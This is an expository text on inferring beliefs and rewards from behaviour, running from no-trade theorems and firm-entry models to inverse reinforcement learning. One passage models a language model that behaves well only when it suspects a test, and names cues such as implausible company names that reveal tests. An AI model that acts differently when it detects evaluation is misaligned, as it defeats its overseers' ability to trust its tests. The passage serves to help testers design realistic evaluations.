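### Why two informed traders may refuse to bet

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied this reasoning to traders who each receive some private information. Their *no-trade theorem* has four premises.

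- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before the information arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would help one of them without hurting another.
- They agree on how likely each piece of information is in each state, though they may disagree about how likely the states are.
- When they trade, it is *common knowledge* that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

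Under these premises, private information never gives anyone a reason to trade. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the traders agreed on a trade that at least one of them strictly preferred to no trade. Since their willingness is common knowledge, they would all be willing in every situation that this common knowledge leaves open. They could therefore have agreed in advance to make the trade whenever one of those situations arose. That plan would have helped someone and hurt nobody, but they had supposedly already made all such trades. (Their agreement about how to read the evidence is needed to rule out side bets on the private information itself.)

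In an example adapted from Milgrom and Stokey, Ann and Bob bet a dollar on the weather. Ann wins if it rains, and Bob wins if it stays dry. A signal with a value from 1 to 5 gives information about the weather.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and rain | Probability of this signal and dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
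| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can't tell signal 1 from signal 2, or 3 from 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The signal is 3, so Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and gives rain a probability of two thirds. Bob knows it is 2 or 3 and gives dry weather a probability of two thirds. If neither thinks about the other, both accept the bet.

Ann and Bob still bet if they think only one step ahead. Ann works out that Bob would like the bet whether the signal was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing new from his acceptance. But she can also work out that Bob would refuse if the signal were 1, because he would know that rain was 80% likely. If Ann saw "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, she could conclude that the signal was 2, which makes dry weather 75% likely, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". So when Ann sees "3 or 4" and Bob accepts, she can conclude that the signal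 is 3, which makes rain and dry weather equally likely. If she is even slightly risk-averse, she refuses.

Ann's private evidence is the same throughout, and on its own it supports a belief of two thirds. Whether she bets depends on how much reasoning she attributes to Bob. An observer who sees her refuse can't tell whether she knows nothing about the weather or knows something and respects Bob's judgment.

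People still trade because the premises often fail. A farmer sells grain in advance to reduce risk, which means some mutually beneficial trades were still available. Traders disagree about what a piece of news means, or don't think through why someone is willing to take the other side. Some enjoy gambling. To infer a belief from a trade, an observer has to know which of these reasons led to it, since the farmer might have sold whatever the forecast was.

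Prices can change even if nobody trades, and these changes are easier to interpret than the prices themselves. The farmer in the earlier example gave rain a probability of one half but, because of the crops, would switch between buying and selling rain tickets at a price of one third. Suppose everyone sees a forecast that is twice as likely to come before rain as before dry weather. The forecast doubles both the farmer's odds on rain, from 1:1 to 2:1, and the odds implied by the switching price, from 1:2 to 1:1. An observer can therefore measure the strength of the evidence from the price change without knowing the farmer's belief or wealth. Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version of this for markets that reopen after traders receive private information.

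They also prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, each trader's belief after the market reopens depends on the trader's original belief and the change in prices, but no longer on the trader's private signal. Even an observer who measured that final belief perfectly would therefore learn nothing more about the signal.

### Guessing what others will do

Sometimes other agents' actions determine the payoffs directly. In one guessing game, each player names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67. If nobody names a number above that, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on. The game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own, is for everyone to name 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the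 game to illustrate depth of reasoning.

Suppose a large group plays a game in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a player who wants to win names 22 and has a particular average in mind, that average must be about 33. The choice identifies this belief well, but not the reasoning behind it. The player may think that everyone else expects random numbers, which average 50, and so will name 33. This is *level-k* reasoning, in which each player assumes that all the others think exactly one step less. Or the player may have seen the results of an earlier game. Even a mathematician who can prove that the equilibrium is 0 should name 22 against people who will average 33, so the choice is not evidence that the player failed to find the equilibrium. Similarly, someone who buys a share because they expect others to pay more for it tomorrow reveals little about what they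 think the company is worth.

Voters face the same kind of problem. Suppose a voter values a win by candidate A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0. A single vote matters only if it breaks a tie. If ties between A and B are very unlikely, voting for B is better when a tie between B and C is at least 10/6, or about 1.7, times as likely as a tie between A and C. This vote for B reflects a belief about how other people will vote, so an observer who infers from it that the voter thinks B would govern best will be wrong.

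A juror's vote can even go against the juror's own evidence. Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and each juror has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that one juror's evidence points to innocence and the other eleven vote according to their evidence. This juror's vote decides the verdict only when all eleven vote to convict. In that case, the odds of guilt are (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1, after counting the juror's own evidence. A juror who cares only about the right verdict should therefore vote to convict whatever their own evidence suggests, so an observer can't infer that evidence from the vote.

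### Separating a belief about a rival from the profit at stake

An analyst who studies competing firms usually wants to know both what a firm expects its rivals to do and how much it would lose if they did it. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, explains why choices alone don't separate the two. Take a firm that decides whether to open a shop in each of many towns. Let $b$ be its belief that a rival will open there too. The firm expects to gain

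$$Q=(1-b)\,\pi_0+b\,\pi_1,$$

where $\pi_0$ is its profit without the rival and $\pi_1$ its profit with the rival, before some private cost that varies from town to town. It opens if $Q$ is larger than this cost. If the analyst knows how the private costs are distributed, the share of towns in which the firm opens reveals $Q$. That leaves one equation with three unknowns.

An analyst who can learn both profits from accounts or sales data can solve for $b$, unless the two profits are equal. In that case, the rival's action doesn't affect the firm's profit, so the firm's choice reveals nothing about what it expects the rival to do.

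Without profit data, the analyst needs something that affects the rival's profit but not the firm's, such as the rival's wage costs. Economists call this requirement an *exclusion restriction*. If the firm behaves differently when the rival's wages change, its belief about the rival must have changed.

| Rival's wages | $Q$ | Belief if the rival costs the firm 20 | Belief if the rival costs the firm 40 | How often the rival opens |
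|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Medium | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60% |
| High | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 30% |

Both accounts fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, and in both the firm earns 10 without the rival. Every belief differs between the two accounts, but in both, 60% of the fall in belief from low to high wages happens between low and medium wages. Aguirregabiria proves that three values of such a variable always identify this proportion.

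The analyst can test the firm's beliefs about the rival by comparing how much of their fall happens between low and medium wages with how much of the fall in the rival's actual openings happens there. In the table, that share is only 40% for the rival's openings, which is lower than for the firm's beliefs, so the beliefs can't be right at all three wage levels. However, a firm whose beliefs were always exactly half the true frequencies would pass the test, because halving every frequency leaves the share unchanged.

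To find the beliefs themselves, the analyst must already know them in two cases. If the firm is right about the rival when wages are low and when they are high, then the rival must cost it 20, and its belief at medium wages must be 0.50, which is ten percentage points too low. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, proved a version of this for firms that plan over many periods. They applied it to McDonald's and Burger King choosing where to open stores in the UK. They assumed that a competitor's existing stores did not directly affect a firm's profit, and that firms had correct beliefs about markets close to those stores. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the results showed significant bias in Burger King's beliefs. Assuming that both firms had correct beliefs everywhere made competition look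 less harmful to profits than it was.

The assumption about nearby markets is plausible, since a firm should know most about places where its rival is already active. But if Burger King was wrong about those markets too, the estimates of its beliefs elsewhere would be wrong.

### Learning what an opponent wants

The observer also needs variation to infer an opponent's preferences. Suppose rangers guard a waterhole on half of all days, and poachers can't predict which. One poacher gains 6 by going on an unguarded day and loses 2 by going on a guarded one. Another, who can outrun any ranger, gains 2 either way. Both expect to gain 2, so they visit equally often, and the rangers can't tell them apart however long they watch. If the rangers start guarding the waterhole every day, the first poacher will stay away and the second will keep coming.

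*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can't guarantee that the leader will find a nearly optimal policy, even with unlimited data. The observer needs to know enough to predict how the follower would respond to other policies, but doesn't need to recover the follower's reward function exactly.

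In their solution, the leader keeps choosing whichever policy should reveal most about the follower's rewards. After an initial exploration phase, the leader's loss from not knowing those rewards exactly shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations halves the loss. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can shrink it faster in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that learned from poachers' responses to an expert's fixed policy. The proof assumes that the follower picks better options more often according to a known formula and that its rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and it covers only games in which each round is separate.

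Small variations may be enough to identify payoffs in theory but useless in practice. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, give the example of a rival that acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 in different settings. These three policies can be enough to identify how the rival affects a firm's payoffs, but only with an enormous amount of data. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. In their real example, American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter in which both airlines appeared, so the data contain little information about what happens when it is inactive. Even the best-measured comparison involving the rival had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

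### When the agent knows that someone is watching

The poachers in these models respond to each patrol as if nobody would learn from their response. A poacher who realised that the rangers were studying these responses could avoid the waterhole until they moved elsewhere, and then return. The observer is then another player, and the agent has a reason to hide what it knows or wants.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an agent in this position reveals about what it knows. An insider knows what a share will be worth. Other people, called *noise traders*, buy and sell random amounts that are unrelated to the share's value. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. The insider knows that a larger order will push the price up.

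Suppose the market makers expect a value of $v_0$ and raise the price by $\lambda$ for each share in the total order. If the true value is $v$ and the insider buys $x$ shares, the expected profit is

$$(v-v_0-\lambda x)\,x,$$

which is largest at $x=(v-v_0)/2\lambda$. At that point, the insider's order moves the price exactly half of the way from $v_0$ to $v$. The market makers, for their part, choose $\lambda$ to suit the insider's behaviour. With normally distributed values and noise, this gives $\lambda=\sigma_v/2\sigma_u$, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the value and $\sigma_u$ that of the noise traders' total order.

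For example, if the expected value is $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, each share ordered adds half a cent to the price. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares, moves the price to $105 on average and expects to make $5,000. Buying 2,000 would move the price to $110 and leave no profit. An observer who assumed that the insider would buy until the price reached the share's true value would conclude that the insider thought the share was worth about $105.

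The trade halves the market makers' uncertainty about the value, measured by its variance. If the noise traders' orders double, the insider doubles its own order, makes twice the profit and reveals the same amount of information. If trading continues over many rounds, the insider reveals the information gradually, and the price reflects all of it by the end.

Market makers who could see the insider's order separately could work out the value exactly, but only while the insider didn't know they could see it. An insider who knew would order differently. A rule that fits an agent's past choices may therefore stop working once the agent learns about it.

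Tests of language models can run into this problem. Suppose a model would gain 1 by misbehaving in ordinary use and lose 4 by misbehaving in a test. It will misbehave only if it thinks the chance of a test is below 20%. Good behaviour in a test could therefore mean that the model doesn't want to misbehave, or that it suspects a test. If the model can tell tests from ordinary use, its behaviour in one may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

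Recognising a test is much like learning from a seller's offer. Suppose one request in a thousand is a test, and an artificial detail, such as an implausible company name, appears in half of all tests but in only one in a thousand ordinary requests. A model that notices this detail should raise its estimate of the probability that the request is a test from 0.1% to 33%, which is above the threshold. Like Kyle's insider, the tester needs tests to look like ordinary requests.

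A tester can also change such a detail while keeping the task the same. If the detail matters only because it makes a test seem more likely, any change in behaviour must come from the model's belief about being tested, just as the rival's wages isolated the firm's belief. Cuhel, Za and Panos used controlled comparisons in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games. The models appeared to treat copies of themselves specially, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. This shows that the models' choices can depend on what they infer about the other party. A model would need that ability to behave differently when it recognised a test, although the result isn't evidence about tests themselves.

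### Language models as traders and poker players

An observer may learn more from a market of several agents than from any one of them, especially if their errors are independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies traded on 50 questions from a benchmark of common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. They started with $100 each and traded in random order for three rounds per question, seeing the current price each time. A copy bought tickets on its answer only if its stated confidence was above the price, and it spent a share of its wealth roughly equal to the difference between the two.

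The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of traders and $\rho$ the correlation. Ten traders at 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and forty were worth hardly more. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, so the market may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

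The copies could see the price, so they might have been imitating each other. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.68, when Begin and colleagues ran models from four families separately and compared each model with itself. Between models from different families, it was 0.40. Much of the correlation seems to come from *preference optimization*, a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that people or other models preferred. Adding this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of models with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion.

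Larger commercial models can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation between human forecasters' errors is 0.1 to 0.3. An observer who sees several models agree should therefore not treat each model's answer as independent evidence, and a trader that knows the other traders are copies of itself should learn little from their trades.

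The market experiment doesn't reveal what the models believed, because the models only stated their confidence, nearly always between 0.9 and 1.0, and Begin and colleagues chose the betting rule that turned it into trades. A different rule would have produced different stakes from the same answers.

Poker tests more directly whether a model learns from other players' choices, since a bet is evidence about the bettor's cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B play two-player poker and asked it for its beliefs about the opponent's hand. They compared 1,084 answers with two calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's answers were closer to the calculation that ignored the actions. The difference was small, 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its 95% confidence interval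 (0.011 to 0.017) excludes zero.

The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. As play went on, it changed its beliefs by three to six times too much, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. An observer who assumed that the model had learned the right amount from each bet would badly misjudge its beliefs. However, these are the beliefs the model stated, and it may have played as if it held others.

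In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, including the same Llama model, as they played games with hidden information. The classifiers predicted facts such as an opponent's card, and in four of five comparisons they were more accurate than what the models said when asked. The classifiers find the most accurate information they can extract, which may not be what a philosopher would call the model's belief. But acting optimally on that information would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. An observer who assumed that each move was the best response to the model's belief would therefore often infer a belief that matched neither the model's statements nor the information inside it.

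## What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover

Unlike separate bets, most actions change the situation in which the agent acts next, so an agent may accept a loss now for a later gain. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem arises when people can demonstrate a task, such as driving or scrambling an egg, but can't write down what makes a performance good.

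Economists study nearly the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

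### A hiker at a junction

Both fields describe the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. A state is the agent's current situation, so unlike the weather in earlier examples, it depends partly on what the agent does. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a low one means the agent cares little about the future.

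The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Observers usually assume that the agent follows the *softmax* rule, which Freedman and colleagues' robot applied to the shopper, but with long-run value in place of immediate value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}},$$

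where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\lambda$ measures how noisy its choices are. The value of a state, $V(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}$, is a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ available there.

Economists usually explain the noise by temporary influences that the agent feels and the observer can't see, such as a sore foot. Computer scientists often assume that the agent values some unpredictability for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two kinds of agent choose with exactly the same probabilities when their amounts of noise match.

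Noise is useful to the observer. If a hiker always takes the left path at a junction, the observer learns only that left is at least as good as right. A reward of zero for everything would explain that, because every action would then be optimal. If the hiker takes the left path on 73% of days and the right path on 27%, the observer also learns by how much left is better. Dividing one softmax probability by the other gives

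$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})}=\frac{Q(\text{left})-Q(\text{right})}{\lambda},$$

and since $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1, the left path is worth about 1 more, measured in units of $\lambda$. (From here on, $\lambda$ is 1.)

That difference in long-run value is all the observer learns at the junction. The hiker may enjoy the left path more, by 1, and think both paths are equally likely to lead to a café. Or the hiker may enjoy both paths equally, but think the left one has a 61% chance of leading to the café and the right one 50%. If each path otherwise ends at an empty hut, and the café is worth 10 more than the hut, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the left path is worth 0.9 × 0.11 × 10 = 0.99 more. Both accounts predict the same choices, to within rounding.

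### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer knows exactly what the hiker expects from each path, so that the chances of 61% and 50% are settled. Many rewards still fit. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change in 1999 and called it *potential-based shaping*. The agent receives a bonus for the state it is about to enter and loses that bonus when it leaves. Over a long course of action, the bonuses and later deductions cancel, leaving only the deduction of $\Phi$ for the starting state. Every course of action from that state therefore loses the same amount. Each long-run value $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, which leaves the softmax choice probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between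 actions in the same state.

For the hiker, let $\Phi$ be 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the left path rises by 0.9 × 0.61 × 10 = 5.49 and the reward for the right path by 4.50, while the reward at the café falls by 10. In the new account, the hiker enjoys the left path itself 0.99 more than the right one and doesn't care whether it ends at the café or the hut.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that nothing else fits. Given the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise level, an observer can assign any values $v(s)$ to the states, and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

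$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with an equivalent result for economic models. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 rewards undetermined, one per state, however long the observer watches.

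If all the values $v(s)$ are zero, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. These rewards describe an agent that doesn't care about the future and most enjoys the actions it takes most often. They fit every softmax agent's choices perfectly. They are an implausible explanation of the hiker's behavior, but the hiker's choices can't rule them out.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

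The accounts lead to different predictions when the paths change. Suppose a landowner reroutes them, and the hiker learns that the left path now has a 50% chance of leading to the café and the right path has a 61% chance.

| Extra enjoyment of the left path | Believed chance of the café before (left, right) | Extra value of the café | Takes the left path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 10 | 50% |
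| 0 | 61%, 50% | 10 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 61%, 50% | 0 | 73% |

If the observer knows the hiker's beliefs at both times, the two remaining unknowns are the extra enjoyment of the left path, $d$, and the extra value of the café, $w$. The choices before the change show that $d+0.099w=1$. The choices after it give the value of $d-0.099w$. If the hiker takes the left path on 62% of days after the change, that value is 0.5, so $d$ is 0.75 and $w$ is about 2.5.

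Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues the same reward in two environments whose transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, an observer can identify the reward except for a constant added throughout. Changing the discount factor works because it changes the weight of future rewards but not of immediate ones. In practice, the observer would more likely compare two people, one more patient than the other, and would have to assume that they want the same things.

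Not every change of environment helps. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same new reward. For example, if the landowner's work makes both paths 10 percentage points likelier to lead to the café, the gap is still 11 points and the hiker's choices don't change. A change that is too small is nearly as useless. If the gap shrinks from 11 points to 10, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured log-odds moves the estimated value of the café by about 1.1.

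More demonstrations reduce such errors, but only for rewards that affect behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Errors in combinations of features that hardly influence what the agent does count for little in this measure.

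A deadline can take the place of a second environment. At the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so if the observer knows what the final position is worth to the agent, they can infer differences in immediate reward from its choices there. They can then use earlier choices to infer how much the agent cares about where it ends up. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout, the agent can reach every state, and its actions vary enough in where they take it. If the reward can change from step to step, the ambiguity returns at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or perhaps because it dislikes A. They choose the reward function that changes least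 often. That is a sensible guess about many agents, but the observer assumes it rather than inferring it from the data.

### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

Economists with data from only one environment usually assume they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assumed a reader who quits a story gets nothing from it afterwards. Under the softmax rule, the value of being at an episode is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of quitting there. An episode where 5% of readers quit is worth 3.0, and one where 20% quit is worth 1.6. From these values and the readers' other choices, the observer can work out every remaining reward.

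Kang calls such an assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because, whatever the policy, some reward function that satisfies the assumption will fit it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice gives wrong rewards that still fit the data perfectly and may predict badly once something changes. The two statements are compatible, but the second matters more to anyone who wants to use the reward. Treating the assumption as harmless is the same mistake as treating state-independent utility as a mere convention in Mr Smith's case.

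Computer scientists more often assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Under this assumption, the hiker can't like the left path itself, so the café must be worth about 10 more than the hut. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues published *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that uses this assumption to separate a reward from its shaping. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" and disabled two of its legs after training. An ant retrained on the inferred reward found a new way to crawl, while one that had learned only to imitate the demonstrations could no longer move forward.

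According to Kang, the method is guaranteed to find the right reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The ant's success is good evidence that an inferred reward can be useful in a new body, but the researchers had written the true reward themselves and knew it suited the method.

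### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

The transition probabilities in these formulas are the ones the agent expects. Observers rarely know those, so they usually measure how often each action leads to each state and assume the agent expects the same. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*.

Suppose the left path really is 11 points likelier to lead to the café, but the hiker thinks that the chances are equal and takes the left path for its views. An observer who knows that the café is worth 10 more to the hiker will attribute 0.99 of the path's extra value to the café and conclude that the hiker hardly cares about the views. In general, if the values of the states are held fixed, the inferred reward for an action is wrong by

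$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[T_{\text{agent}}(s'\mid s,a)-T_{\text{observer}}(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]V(s').$$

A second environment can make this worse. If the landowner reroutes the paths and the hiker doesn't find out, the hiker will keep taking the left path on 73% of days. An observer who assumes the hiker knows about the change will conclude the café is worth nothing to the hiker, even if the café is the only reason for the walk.

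An observer can't tell from the fit whether the agent believes the transition probabilities the observer has assumed. The formula that Cao and colleagues derived gives a reward for every softmax policy under *any* transition probabilities. An observer could assume the hiker believes the left path leads to the moon and still find a reward that explains every choice. So unless something restricts the reward, a single policy reveals nothing about the agent's world model. This is the same problem as in the umbrella example and the reweighting of Mr Smith's beliefs, except that the beliefs are now about where actions lead instead of the weather.

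Rawat and Rust ask whether a policy could determine the discount factor, the reward and the belief together. This looks difficult because, with ten states and two actions, the policy provides only ten independent numbers, while the observer must infer one discount factor, 20 rewards and 180 independent transition probabilities.

The observer can still recover beliefs when the goal is known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. The states are the scores within a game, and the actions are the directions of the serve. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The long-run value of a serve is then the probability the server assigns to winning the game after choosing it, so the choices carry information only about beliefs.

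Suppose a server leads 40–30 and expects to win 75% of games that go to deuce. Winning the next point wins the game, while losing it leaves a 75% chance of winning, so the point is worth 0.25. If the server's choices show that serving wide is worth 0.01 more than serving down the middle, the server must think that a wide serve is 4 percentage points more likely to win the point. The choices reveal only the difference between the two chances, so Anderson and colleagues also had to assume that the beliefs follow a formula with few unknowns.

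Tennis suits the method unusually well because a server wants to win, the rules define winning, and the same few situations recur thousands of times. But a server who saves energy for the next game or hides a favourite serve for a later one is not maximising the chance of winning the current game, and the analysis would attribute the difference to a strange belief.

### Agents that make mistakes

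The softmax rule allows for random mistakes but not for the predictable ways people forget, plan badly and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming any particular degree of rationality. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees the policy $p(R)$ and wants to know $R$.

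An agent's reward function can't be recovered from its policy without further assumptions, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without such assumptions, a machine trying to help a person can't limit the damage by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

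Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not favor the natural explanation, "wants to win at chess but overlooks pins", over every contrived one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider these pairs, all of which fit the same person.

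| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces the person's policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

None of the pairs in the table can be much more complex than the true explanation. The shortest program that describes the true planner and reward will produce the person's policy once it has an added instruction that runs the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into any pair in the table. If a few biases and goals compress a lifetime of behaviour into a short program, the contrived pairs also have short programs.

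They then argue that the true explanation is probably more complex. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A reasonable account of these people has to specify how much of each price was preference and how much was bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine the answers, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, answer differently. An explanation that includes those decisions needs a longer program than one that just reproduces the behaviour.

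This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it with examples. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language. In a language built for the purpose, the true explanation could be a single character. They exclude such languages by considering only those that can express simple operations briefly, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

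Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back before planning, gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. Yet a machine that maximised the reversed reward would give the person the opposite of what they want. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on the language used to describe them. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise costs, the description of a person who pursues rewards would need the extra minus sign.

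Looking inside a person's brain could help an observer choose between descriptions of how the person makes decisions. If the brain clearly compares options before acting, the observer could rule out a planner that ignores its reward. But this wouldn't quite settle which description is right, because someone would still have to decide which part of the brain's mechanism counts as the reward and which as the bias.

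People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose building a small number of them into the machine so that it can infer preferences too. That seems the right response, and it makes the result less alarming than it first sounds, because an observer who assumes that people are roughly rational most of the time has already excluded every pair in the reversed camp. But the observer has to get that assumption from somewhere other than the behaviour it is used to interpret.

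### Slightly wrong assumptions

Any workable assumption about rationality will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred rewards. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the observer assumes twice as much noise as there is, every reward function that fits the agent's choices is doubled, and the order of the agent's priorities is still correct.

An error in the discount factor leads to a larger mistake. The hiker enjoys both paths equally and prefers the left one only because it more often leads to the café. An observer who knows the chances and the café's value, but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, can attribute only 0.55 of the left path's extra value to the café. The observer therefore concludes that the hiker enjoys the left path itself 0.45 more than the right one. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly assume that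 the agent doesn't care about the future at all. Such a method would attribute the whole difference to enjoyment of the path.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because repeating them makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a shopper misreads a label and picks the worse of two products 95 times in 100. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, so an observer using it infers that the shopper values the worse product 2.9 units more than the better one.

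*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an agent can depart from the standard models of behaviour before an observer who relies on them draws false conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting errors and finds that even very mild departures can make them very large. An observer with a nearly correct model may still make only small errors, but has no easy way of knowing, because a wrong model can fit the agent's behaviour as well as a right one.

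### What the observer can predict anyway

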